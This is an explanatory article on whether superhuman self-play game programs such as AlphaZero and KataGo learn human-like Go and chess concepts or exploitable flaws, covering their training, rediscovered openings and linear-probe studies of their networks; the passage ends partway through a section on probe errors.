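# Whether superhuman game-playing systems learn human-interpretable concepts or exploit weaknesses in neural networks

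## How self-play systems learn, and what they might be learning

In self-play training, a game-playing program learns only from games against itself or its earlier versions. The best-known examples come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from the rules alone, and then AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by nearly the same method. Other developers have since used this approach to build open-source programs, including KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess. All of these programs became stronger than any human player.

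Strong human players rely on strategies and ideas that they can name and teach. A program trained by self-play may have learned the same ideas, or different ones that work at least as well. It may also have learned tricks that work only because its one opponent, itself, has the same weaknesses. Telling these apart requires some vocabulary from the two games and a fairly exact understanding of the training.

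### Some terms from Go and chess

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties. Connected stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, then takes its stones off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move.

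An eye is an empty space that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, or "alive", because the opponent would have to fill both and can't fill either one first without leaving a stone that has no liberties. The player with the higher total of stones and surrounded points at the end wins.

Three more terms come up often. A ko is a position in which the players could take turns recapturing a single stone forever. The rules forbid immediate recapture, so a player who wants to recapture must first move elsewhere. A ladder is a chase in which one side repeatedly puts a fleeing group in atari, sometimes across the whole board. A single stone far away in the ladder's path can decide the outcome. A joseki is an established sequence of corner moves that players regard as good for both sides.

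In chess, material is the total value of the pieces a player has left, mobility is how freely those pieces can move, and king safety is how well the king is sheltered from attack. A sacrifice gives up material on purpose to get something else, often an attack on the king. Programmers have long written such ideas into chess software by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the conventional program that AlphaZero played against in 2017, scored a position by adding up weighted features, including material, mobility and king safety. These three features are concepts in the sense used here, because each is a property of a position that can be stated as a function of the board.

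### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which has one neural network with two outputs, (p, v). For any position, p is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, and v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win, where +1 means a certain win for the player to move. The part of the network that produces p is the policy network and the part that produces v is the value network, though the two share most of their layers. The network's input includes only where each side's stones are now, where they were in the previous seven positions, and whose turn it is. The network's weights, θ, are random at the start, so p and v are useless at first.

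The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest p. It first looks ahead with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, or tree search for short. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare the policy network to a player's intuition and the search to the player's working out of what would happen next. Each step of the search is a visit. A visit starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree of possible continuations, at each point taking the move with the highest value of Q + U. Here Q is the average result that earlier visits found for that move, and U is a bonus:

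U = k · p · √(all visits so far) / (1 + visits to this move)

The constant k sets how widely the search explores. The bonus is large for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. When the search reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes the resulting v in the average for each move that led there.

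After a fixed number of visits (1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's training, 800 in AlphaZero's), the search returns a new list of move probabilities, π. A move's probability is its visit count raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a "temperature", divided by the sum of the same quantity over all moves. When τ is 1, each move's probability equals its share of the visits; a lower τ concentrates π on the most visited move. The program plays both sides, searching before each move and picking the move according to π, until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw.

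Training adjusts θ so as to make one number, the loss, smaller:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared gap between the predicted and the actual result. The term −π·log p is shorthand for the sum of −π times the logarithm of p over all legal moves, and it is smallest when p equals π. The last term multiplies the sum of all the squared weights by a small constant c, which is 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

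### One step with numbers

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a typical case in which the network at first favours a move that wins a pawn, then the search finds a dangerous reply and the visits shift to a safer move. Suppose there are three legal moves: A wins the pawn, B is the safer move and C is a poor move. The figures here are invented except for k = 1.5, which is the value in Braun's system. The network starts with v = 0.2 and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

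After 16 visits, A has had 11, B 3 and C 2. A's bonus is then 1.5 × 0.60 × 4 / 12 = 0.30, and B's is 1.5 × 0.30 × 4 / 4 = 0.45. B therefore gets the next visit unless A's average result is better by more than 0.15. By now some of A's visits have reached the dangerous reply and lowered its average, so B gets the next visit and most of the later ones.

| Move | p before | Visits out of 100 | Target π | p after one step |
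|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wins a pawn) | 0.600 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.513 |
| B (safer) | 0.300 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.383 |
| C | 0.100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.104 |

The policy term of the loss is −(0.20 log 0.60 + 0.70 log 0.30 + 0.10 log 0.10), or about 1.18 with natural logarithms. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if p matched π exactly. If the player to move goes on to win, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and training pushes v up. If that player loses, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 and training pushes v down. The last column shows what happens to p after one fairly large step, which lowers A's raw score (before conversion to a probability) by 0.2 and raises B's by the same amount. A real step is much smaller and averages over thousands of positions; AlphaGo Zero used 2,048 at a time.

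The target π is the same whether the game is won or lost. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that π is available as soon as the search ends, while the other target, z, is known only when the game ends and then applies to every position in it. The policy network is therefore copying the search, and the search relies on the value network's estimates. Apart from the rules, the results of finished games are the only check on those estimates, and the program played both sides of every game.

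The updated network then plays the next games. Its searches start from better probabilities, so they produce better training targets. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The same training method works for different games, but DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each one, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

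### What "superhuman" means

A program is superhuman if it is stronger than the best human players in ordinary games. Whether it meets that standard depends heavily on the number of search visits it gets per move, so a result against a program is hard to interpret without that number. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter slightly below the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the strongest KataGo network of that year played like a weak professional without search and became superhuman somewhere beyond 128 visits per move. For a KataGo network from the end of 2023, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*,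 put the threshold at 64 visits.

A program rated only on games against closely related programs can look stronger than it is, so Silver and colleagues tied their rating scale to AlphaGo's matches against humans. The KataGo project, which has collected more than 106 million training games from volunteers' computers since 2020, also warns that its ratings may be mildly inflated because its networks play only each other.

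A superhuman system can still lose to a human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The handicap gave Shin an estimated lead of 18.5 points, which he protected by avoiding fights. He won through ordinary good play with a head start, so the result does not challenge KataGo's superiority in even games.

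### What a program could learn from itself

Some of what a system learns through self-play holds against any opponent. In Go, for example, a group with two eyes is alive whoever the opponent is. But if neither side ever tries a certain kind of attack, a network that would answer it badly never loses a game because of that weakness, and gets no examples from which to learn better. A bad habit of this kind can last through millions of games and still fail against the first new opponent who tries the attack. A program could easily end up with sound knowledge of the positions it often reaches and untested habits everywhere else.

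Researchers disagree about how large the untested part is likely to be. Wang and colleagues reason that self-play will already have found most of the easy exploits and trained the program against them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that facing only one opponent, with the same strength and reasoning as the program itself, discourages exploration and lets training get stuck. These views are compatible if the easy exploits lie close to the program's usual games and the ones that survive training lie far from them.

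Search also offers some protection. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that a neural network's evaluations contain random-looking errors, and that tree search tends to cancel them out by averaging over many positions. The errors cancel only if some evaluations are too high and others too low. If the value network misjudges every position in a line of play in the same way, the average is also wrong, and visiting more positions of the same kind won't correct it.

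Whether a program learned human concepts or exploited flaws is several questions, which can have different answers. One is whether its strategies resemble human ones, which the game records can show. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, discovered several joseki that professionals use. Another is whether the network represents human concepts, which requires examining its internal activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) explains that earlier networks in which researchers had found recognisable concepts had learned from human data, so the concepts might have come from that data. AlphaZero learned without human data, so nobody could assume that it would represent such concepts too.

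The remaining question is whether its play has flaws that an otherwise weak player can exploit. No program plays Go perfectly, so a stronger player can always punish mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of games but lost to human amateurs.

A system can play without exploitable flaws, make human-looking moves, or represent human concepts, and any one of these can be true without the others. Chess programmers have built endgame tables that list the best move in every position with six or fewer pieces. These tables have no flaws to exploit, but they contain no concept of king safety. Human-looking moves don't prove human concepts either, because a search in Go can find a ladder by playing it out move by move, even if nothing in the network corresponds to "ladder". A network may also track king safety accurately but weigh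 it so differently from a grandmaster that its sacrifices look absurd to the grandmaster.

A network that represents a concept can still have flaws. The representation may be accurate in the positions that self-play produces but wrong in ones it never reached, or it may not affect the choice of move. McGrath and colleagues state that their method, which reads concepts out of the network's activations, measures correlation and cannot establish cause.

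## Human strategies that self-play rediscovered

DeepMind found from the games of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero that both programs had rediscovered much of what human players already knew. They didn't always learn it in the order humans did, and they later dropped some of it.

### Corner sequences in Go

Silver and colleagues published games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself at three points in its three-day training run. At 3 hours, it chased captures greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, it had the basics of life and death, territory and influence (strength that faces open parts of the board). The 70-hour game has several battles and a complicated ko, and White wins by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

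Silver and colleagues also searched the training games for five joseki that are common in professional play, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer, and found all five. The published timeline marks when each one first appeared, counting rotated and mirrored versions as the same sequence.

A joseki's first appearance in self-play is weak evidence that the program prefers it, because training is designed to make the program try unusual moves. Random noise makes up a quarter of the move probabilities at the start of each search, and the program picks each of its first 30 moves at random in proportion to search visits instead of always taking the most visited one. All five joseki also stayed rare throughout the run, with the most frequent below about 0.4% and the rarest below about 0.0025%.

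A separate timeline is better evidence. It shows the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often at different stages of training, whether or not people play them. At 10 hours, the most frequent was a weak corner move, probably the 1-1 point, which appears in the timeline. This is the extreme corner of the board, where a stone has only two liberties and surrounds nothing. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play often. A player enters a corner on the point three lines in from both edges and takes the territory there, while the opponent gains influence outside. AlphaGo Zero then found a new variation and played it more often. Silver and colleagues describe the variants it finally settled on as previously unknown.

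Ladders are among the first things a human player learns, but AlphaGo Zero understood them surprisingly late, long after it had picked up much subtler ideas. Silver and colleagues don't explain this. A likely reason is that a ladder can extend across the whole board. A person learns that each move in the chase forces the next, and can then follow the diagonal by eye. Each layer of AlphaGo Zero's network combines information only from neighbouring points, so a stone on the far side of the board can affect the evaluation of a ladder only through many layers. The search would have to follow one line for dozens of moves to reach the outcome, and early in training it spreads its visits over too many moves to get that deep.

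Silver and colleagues also compared AlphaGo Zero with professionals over whole games. They trained a second network of the same design to imitate human moves from amateur games, then counted how often each network's top choice matched the professional's move in professional games. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of the moves. AlphaGo Zero's network matched 49.0% after its three-day run, and a larger version matched 51.3% after 40 days. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

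Silver and colleagues take the lower accuracy as a sign that AlphaGo Zero's strategy may be qualitatively different from human play. But the two also overlap a lot. On a board with 361 points, a network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time, 90% as often as a network trained to imitate people. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because many positions have one obvious move, such as saving a large group from capture.

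### Twelve chess openings

Chess notation names each square by a letter and a number. "1.e4" means that White's first move puts a pawn on e4, and "1...c5" means that Black replies by putting a pawn on c5. N stands for a knight, B for a bishop and O-O for castling, a move that shelters the king behind its pawns.

Silver and colleagues tracked how often AlphaZero's self-play games used each of the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database. They report that, over the course of training, AlphaZero discovered all 12 by itself and played each frequently. They then had the trained program play 100 games against Stockfish from each opening, 50 with each colour.

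| Opening | Moves | As White: won, drawn, lost | As Black: won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Opening | 1.c4 | 20, 30, 0 | 8, 40, 2 |
| Queen's Gambit | 1.d4 d5 2.c4 | 16, 34, 0 | 1, 47, 2 |
| Queen's Pawn Game | 1.d4 Nf6 2.Nf3 | 24, 26, 0 | 3, 47, 0 |
| Queen's Pawn Game | 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 | 17, 33, 0 | 5, 44, 1 |
| King's Indian Defence | 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 g6 3.Nc3 | 16, 34, 0 | 0, 48, 2 |
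| French Defence | 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 | 39, 11, 0 | 4, 46, 0 |
| Sicilian Defence | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 d6 | 17, 32, 1 | 4, 43, 3 |
| Sicilian Defence | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 Nc6 | 11, 39, 0 | 3, 46, 1 |
| Sicilian Defence | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 e6 | 17, 31, 2 | 3, 40, 7 |
| Ruy Lopez | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 | 27, 22, 1 | 6, 44, 0 |
| Caro-Kann Defence | 1.e4 c6 | 25, 25, 0 | 4, 45, 1 |
| Réti Opening | 1.Nf3 Nf6 | 13, 36, 1 | 7, 43, 0 |

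AlphaZero won 290 of these 1,200 games and lost 24, which shows that it could play well from positions people had picked. The self-play frequencies indicate whether it would have picked them itself. But because the list of openings came from people, the table could not have included an opening that AlphaZero played often and people ignored.

The table's opening names do not always match the openings AlphaZero preferred. After the moves listed for the King's Indian, its preferred reply was 3...d5, which turns the game into a different opening, the Grünfeld Defence. People know the Grünfeld well, so this is still a match with human play.

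AlphaZero's shogi openings only partly matched human ones. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other, deviating from it on the first move. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, so avoiding a common human opening doesn't seem to have hurt its results much.

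### When the openings appeared

McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero's chess network through a million training steps of 4,096 positions each. They looked only at the policy network's move probabilities, without search. The probabilities of the opening moves stayed roughly uniform for about 25,000 steps. Then 1.e4 and 1.d4 rose quickly, and 1.e4 became a fully accepted move within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. After 1.e4 e5, the network adopted both 2.Nf3 and 2.d4 for White, then dropped 2.d4 almost as fast.

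Black's replies to 1.e4 changed just as sharply. Black has 20 legal replies, and four of them (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) are classical human choices. At the start these four had a combined probability of 20%, as they would if every reply were equally likely. That rose to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The rest of the run refined these preferences much more slowly.

The random games used to start training probably don't explain such a sudden change. A network would not be expected to learn openings from them, but McGrath and colleagues calculate that training uses up the initial stock of a million positions in under 250 steps. By step 25,000, the program had replaced the network that generates its games 25 times. McGrath and colleagues warn that replacing it more or less often would shift the timing of the change.

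Their explanation is that the network first had to learn what pieces are worth, which it mostly did between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. Until a player can use a better position to win material, and knows that material matters, a good first move like 1.e4 has no visible advantage over a poor one like 1.f3.

### Fewer options for AlphaZero, more for people

Over the course of training AlphaZero narrowed down its first moves, while people, over five centuries, widened theirs. McGrath and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is larger the more evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

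H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of move i, and H is the entropy in bits. White has 20 legal first moves. If all are equally likely, as they are when AlphaZero starts training, H = −20 × (1/20) × log₂(1/20) = log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, H had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three separate runs. The number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy is 2^H, so AlphaZero went from 20 effective first moves to between about 7 and 8.

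The first move in recorded human games between 1400 and 1800 has an entropy of only 0.33 bits, or 1.3 effective moves. This is about the same as playing 1.e4 in 94% of games and one other move in the rest. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy in top-level play had risen to 1.87 bits, or 3.7 effective moves.

The human and machine entropies move toward each other from opposite directions, but there are several reasons not to read too much into this. The figure for early human play comes from 135 surviving games by players who shared a tradition. Human players also inherited their starting point from other people, whereas AlphaZero began with no preferences. AlphaZero's final entropy probably overstates the range of moves it favours, because its training games include deliberate randomness that gives every move some probability. For the same reason, McGrath and colleagues caution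 against making much of its late preference for 1.d4. Entropy also measures only spread, so two players could have identical entropies without sharing a favourite move.

### Four training runs and the Ruy Lopez

McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero that differed only in their random starting weights and the random choices made during training. If the rules of chess alone fixed what AlphaZero learns, the runs would end up with the same preferences. The researchers checked this on the Ruy Lopez, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, one of the oldest openings in chess. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6. Experts long considered the alternative, the Berlin Defence (3...Nf6), slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, promoted it at top level. Many now rate the two moves as equally good.

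| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs ended up strongly preferring the Berlin and two the traditional move. But in every run the two moves together received between 93.5% and 94.8% of the probability, in a position with 30 legal replies. All four networks favored the same two moves as human experts, and chance early in training seems to have determined which one each network preferred. McGrath and colleagues read the split as some support for the human view that neither move is clearly better.

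Human experts undervalued the Berlin Defence for a long time before they worked out how Black should handle the resulting positions. AlphaZero adopted it much faster, after around 100,000 training steps in the run that was studied in detail.

### Kramnik's reading of the games

Opening statistics leave out most of a chess game. For the rest, McGrath and colleagues relied on Kramnik, one of the paper's authors. They saved copies of the network after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps, and had each copy play 100 games against the next. Before seeing any of the other results, Kramnik described how the copies' play differed, so those results could not have influenced him.

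The 32,000-step copy won all 100 games against the 16,000-step copy. Kramnik thought the earlier copy lost because it misjudged material in complicated positions and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The 64,000-step copy then beat the 32,000-step copy by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik saw king safety as the main difference. The weaker copy underestimated attacks and long-term sacrifices against it and overestimated its own attacks. In the last pairing, the 128,000-step copy won 52 games and lost 8 (the published counts, with draws, add up to only 80). Kramnik thought it was much better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted the material its opponent sacrificed, defended well and won with the extra pieces.

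Any chess teacher would recognize that order, material first and king safety later. Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before positional play, where the benefit of a move may take much longer to appear. McGrath and colleagues tested this with ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, playing 1,000 games from each set for each pair of network copies. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the program gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The gains were larger in the sharp openings both times, as Kramnik expected, but the differences are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

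### The argument from convergence

A few people drew a general lesson from such matches as soon as AlphaGo Zero appeared. In *Conversations with AlphaGo* (2017), Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association note that its openings and endgames had "converged on ours". They conclude that centuries of human play had not been entirely on the wrong track, though they found some of its middle-game judgements "truly mysterious". Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

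1. People and self-play programs reached many of the same moves.
2. The programs learned nothing from human games, and people had these moves before the programs existed.
3. When two learners with no shared data reach the same result, something else that they have in common probably explains it.
4. What they have in common is the game, with its board, its rules and its way of deciding who wins.

So the game itself probably explains the match, rather than human tradition or some peculiarity of neural networks.

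The claim that the programs learned nothing from human games holds up well. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules, the grid of the board and the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original. They didn't stop it from filling in its own eyes, a blunder that all earlier Go programs had been built to avoid. The original AlphaGo, by contrast, had learned modern joseki because its training started with human games (DeepMind, 2017), so finding joseki in its play wouldn't show that self-play had rediscovered them. Today's grandmasters prepare with computers, which complicates any comparison with recent games, but people were playing the Ruy Lopez centuries before computers existed.

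The claim that human players and self-play systems have only the game in common is weaker, because they also share limitations. Both start as beginners who can't see far ahead, and both improve by playing opponents who can't either. A move can do well under those conditions even if perfect play would refute it. After 47 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's most common corner sequence was one that professionals also play, but with more training it preferred a different one. Such a match shows that a move works well against players of a certain strength, but not that it is best.

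The best moves in Go on a 7-by-7 board are nearly known, which allows a partial check on whether people and programs agree because the moves are right. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) compares earlier human analyses with a large collection of openings computed by the program. The main human lines come out as optimal under Chinese rules, with Black winning by 9 points, so the agreement does seem to reflect correct play. However, most human analyses overlooked a cut by White that appears to reduce Black's win from 9 points to 8 under Japanese rules. Few seriously considered another move that may be just as good as the usual ones under Chinese rules, possibly because it makes what Go players call bad shape. In one position, KataGo rates 12 moves as equally good. The project describes these results as unproven, and KataGo could share a blind spot with the human analysts.

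#### Did researchers find only what they looked for?

Much of the evidence came from looking for moves that people already knew. Silver and colleagues searched for five known joseki and 12 popular openings. Some of McGrath and colleagues' charts include only moves that a person had played at least once. Kramnik also used chess players' existing vocabulary to describe what he saw. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) argues more generally that people who study AlphaZero's games by hand see them through human knowledge, which limits what they can discover.

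This selection of successes is a good reason not to conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge is mostly human. The five joseki don't show how many others AlphaGo Zero never played, or how many sequences of its own it had. But the selection gives little reason to doubt the matches themselves, because several results didn't depend on it. AlphaGo Zero could have favoured any corner sequences, and one of its favourites was the 3-3 invasion. The 49% agreement with professionals covers all the positions tested. The four classical replies to 1.e4 hold 80% of the total probability, so unfamiliar replies have at most 20%. The shogi comparison failed for one of the two openings, so a match wasn't guaranteed.

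#### How surprising is a match?

Perhaps any competent player would end up with the same few moves. Suppose the four replies AlphaZero plays most often to 1.e4 are exactly the four classical ones. A random choice of four from the 20 legal replies would give that set 1 time in 4,845. If a crude sense of danger had already ruled out ten replies, the chance would be 1 in 210, and with only six sensible replies left it would be 1 in 15. This agreement is therefore impressive only to the extent that bad moves are hard to recognise.

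This objection partly supports the argument from convergence, since the game determines which moves are sensible. But it undermines any inference to deep shared understanding, because a rough idea of what pieces are worth and how freely they can move might be enough to find 1.e4.

Longer sequences are a harder test. With about 25 legal moves at each turn, there are 25⁶, or roughly 244 million, ways to play the next three moves by each side. In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero's preferred continuation of the Ruy Lopez after 3...a6 was 4.Ba4 Be7 5.O-O Nf6 6.Re1 b5 7.Bb3 O-O, eight moves that lead to one of the most heavily analysed positions in human chess. Some of those moves are close to forced (the bishop has to retreat when a pawn attacks it), so the match is less surprising than the count suggests, but a rough idea of piece values would hardly produce the whole line. Agreement at this depth isn't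 typical, however. McGrath and colleagues charted ten six-move continuations after 3.Bb5, the four that one AlphaZero run preferred and the six that grandmasters played most, and the two lists appear not to overlap.

#### Same moves, different reasons

Two players can also make the same move for different reasons. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a Go player who posts as Uberdude noted that the same corner sequence occurred in eight of 20 games between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version whose training had started from human games. The sequence didn't appear in a database of professional games. AlphaGo Zero was always on the side that captured the inside stones, and it won seven of the eight games. The sequence required both programs to choose its moves, so each presumably rated it at least even for its own side. Unless both rated it exactly even, their evaluations conflicted.

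People and programs could play the same joseki or opening for different reasons. A grandmaster may play the Berlin because of a plan for the endgame that often follows, while AlphaZero may play it because that move got the most search visits in similar positions. DeepMind (2018) lists king safety and pawn structure among the human motifs that AlphaZero discovered, and Kramnik's account of the games is consistent with this. But a program could give the same impression just by refuting more attacks through search.

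## Testing for human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues examined the neural network without the search, to separate what the network had learned from what the search finds. When the network evaluates a position, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. If a very simple calculation can recover a human concept from those activations, the network has probably computed that concept or something close to it.

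### How a linear probe works

McGrath and colleagues represent a concept as a function c that assigns a number to each position. For the bishop pair, c is 1 if the player to move has one bishop on light squares and one on dark squares, and 0 otherwise. For mobility, c is a chess program's score comparing the two sides' mobility.

AlphaZero's chess network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, 256 for every square of the board. Testing one concept in one layer takes four steps:

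1. Calculate c for a large set of positions.
2. Feed the same positions to the network and record the layer's activations, z.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that bring g(z) = w·z + b as close as possible to c. Here w·z means each activation times its own weight, all added up.
4. Compare g(z) with c on positions that played no part in step 3.

The function g is a linear probe. Fitting it changes only w and b, not the network. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe also applies the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

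Step 3 looks for the w and b that minimise

mean of (g(z) − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

The second term, weighted by λ, makes the probe sparse by pushing most of its weights to exactly zero. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit chance patterns in the data. A more powerful probe could also compute the concept itself from scattered facts about the pieces, so its success would be weak evidence that the network represents the concept.

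The score for step 4 is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average of c over the test positions. Suppose a layer had only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the fit gave g = 2a₁ − a₂ + 0.5. With invented figures for four test positions:

| Position | a₁ | a₂ | Probe's answer, g | True mobility score, c | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
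| 3 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.0 | −3 | 1.00 |

The squared errors add up to 1.5. The true scores average 0, and their squared distances from that average add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. So r² = 1 − 1.5/20 = 0.925. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that gave the average every time would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the share of correct answers minus 1, so 90% correct gives 0.8 and guessing gives 0.

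McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer and for many saved copies of the network from different stages of training, so they could chart when in training and in which layers each concept became readable. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that the bishop pair, for instance, is clearest in the middle to late layers, very late in training.

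### Data and controls

The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, a large database of human games. For concepts with a numerical value, McGrath and colleagues fitted each probe on 100,000 positions, chose λ with another 30,000 and calculated the score on a further 30,000.

The researchers took 93 concepts from the hand-written evaluation formula of Stockfish 8. These are 13 basic evaluations, including material, king safety, threats and the total score, counted separately for each player and phase of the game. The researchers also wrote 116 concepts of their own, mostly simpler facts about forks, pins, open files and pawn structure.

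A high score alone is weak evidence that the network has learned a concept, because some concepts are easy to calculate from the positions of the pieces. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the network's raw input. If a probe does equally well there, the network's layers have contributed nothing. To check that the probes could not fit just anything, they trained some to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere. They also made a comparison with the network before any training, because spreading the input over more numbers can by itself make a concept easier to read.

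No layer can add information about a position, because everything is already in the input. But information can be present and still be hard to extract, as in an encrypted picture. When a score rises from one layer to the next, the network has rearranged the information so that a weighted sum is enough to extract the concept.

### What the probes found in AlphaZero

The total Stockfish score could be read from the network's activations surprisingly well. Its r² was very low early in training and began to climb after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onward. Many other concepts became readable from about 32,000 steps, in the same period that AlphaZero adopted the standard openings. A second training run gave much the same results.

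Threats became readable gradually over the first several layers. A bishop's move across the board, like a ladder in Go, takes several layers to trace. One of the yes-or-no concepts is whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were the opponent's turn. The score for this concept kept rising through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself, and not only the search, computes at least one move ahead, including the opponent's options.

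In well-trained networks, the scores for some other concepts peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. These were Stockfish's versions of material, threats and imbalance, which compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. The network may use this information for a further calculation and then drop it, or may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. McGrath and colleagues also tested a plain count of material, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The difference between the two players' counts became easier to read in deeper layers. So the late layers still contain a material balance, but it resembles the plain count more than Stockfish's version, which adjusts for the position.

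The probes could hardly read several pawn concepts, such as the number of a player's pawns that stand on the same colour of square as the player's only bishop. AlphaZero may still represent these concepts. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a concept about pawns may depend on many activations at once, and the sparsity penalty discourages a probe from using so many. The same difficulty can affect concepts about other pieces. If the network marks a capturable queen by an activation at the queen's square, a sparse probe may include only the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest.

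Research on the board game Othello also suggests that a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the first linear probes for the board state in an Othello network had high error rates. More complex probes reduced the error to 1.7%, and later researchers succeeded with linear probes.

McGrath and colleagues admit that there is no clear cutoff score above which a concept counts as represented. An r² of 0.75, for example, leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. They find a sharp jump in the score during training or between layers more convincing than any particular value. That seems right, since the same kind of probe on the same positions can only improve if the activations have changed.

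DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's network, so outsiders could not check these results directly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, used Leela Chess Zero networks, which have nearly the same design and also learned by self-play, to repeat part of the work. They tested eight concepts, plus random labels, in 12 saved copies from different stages of training. The results were very similar to those for AlphaZero. The network first learned to represent whether its king was in check, then threats to either queen.

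### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors made by the probe for the total Stockfish score at the tenth layer of the fully trained network. These were the worst 0.05% of its errors, or about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

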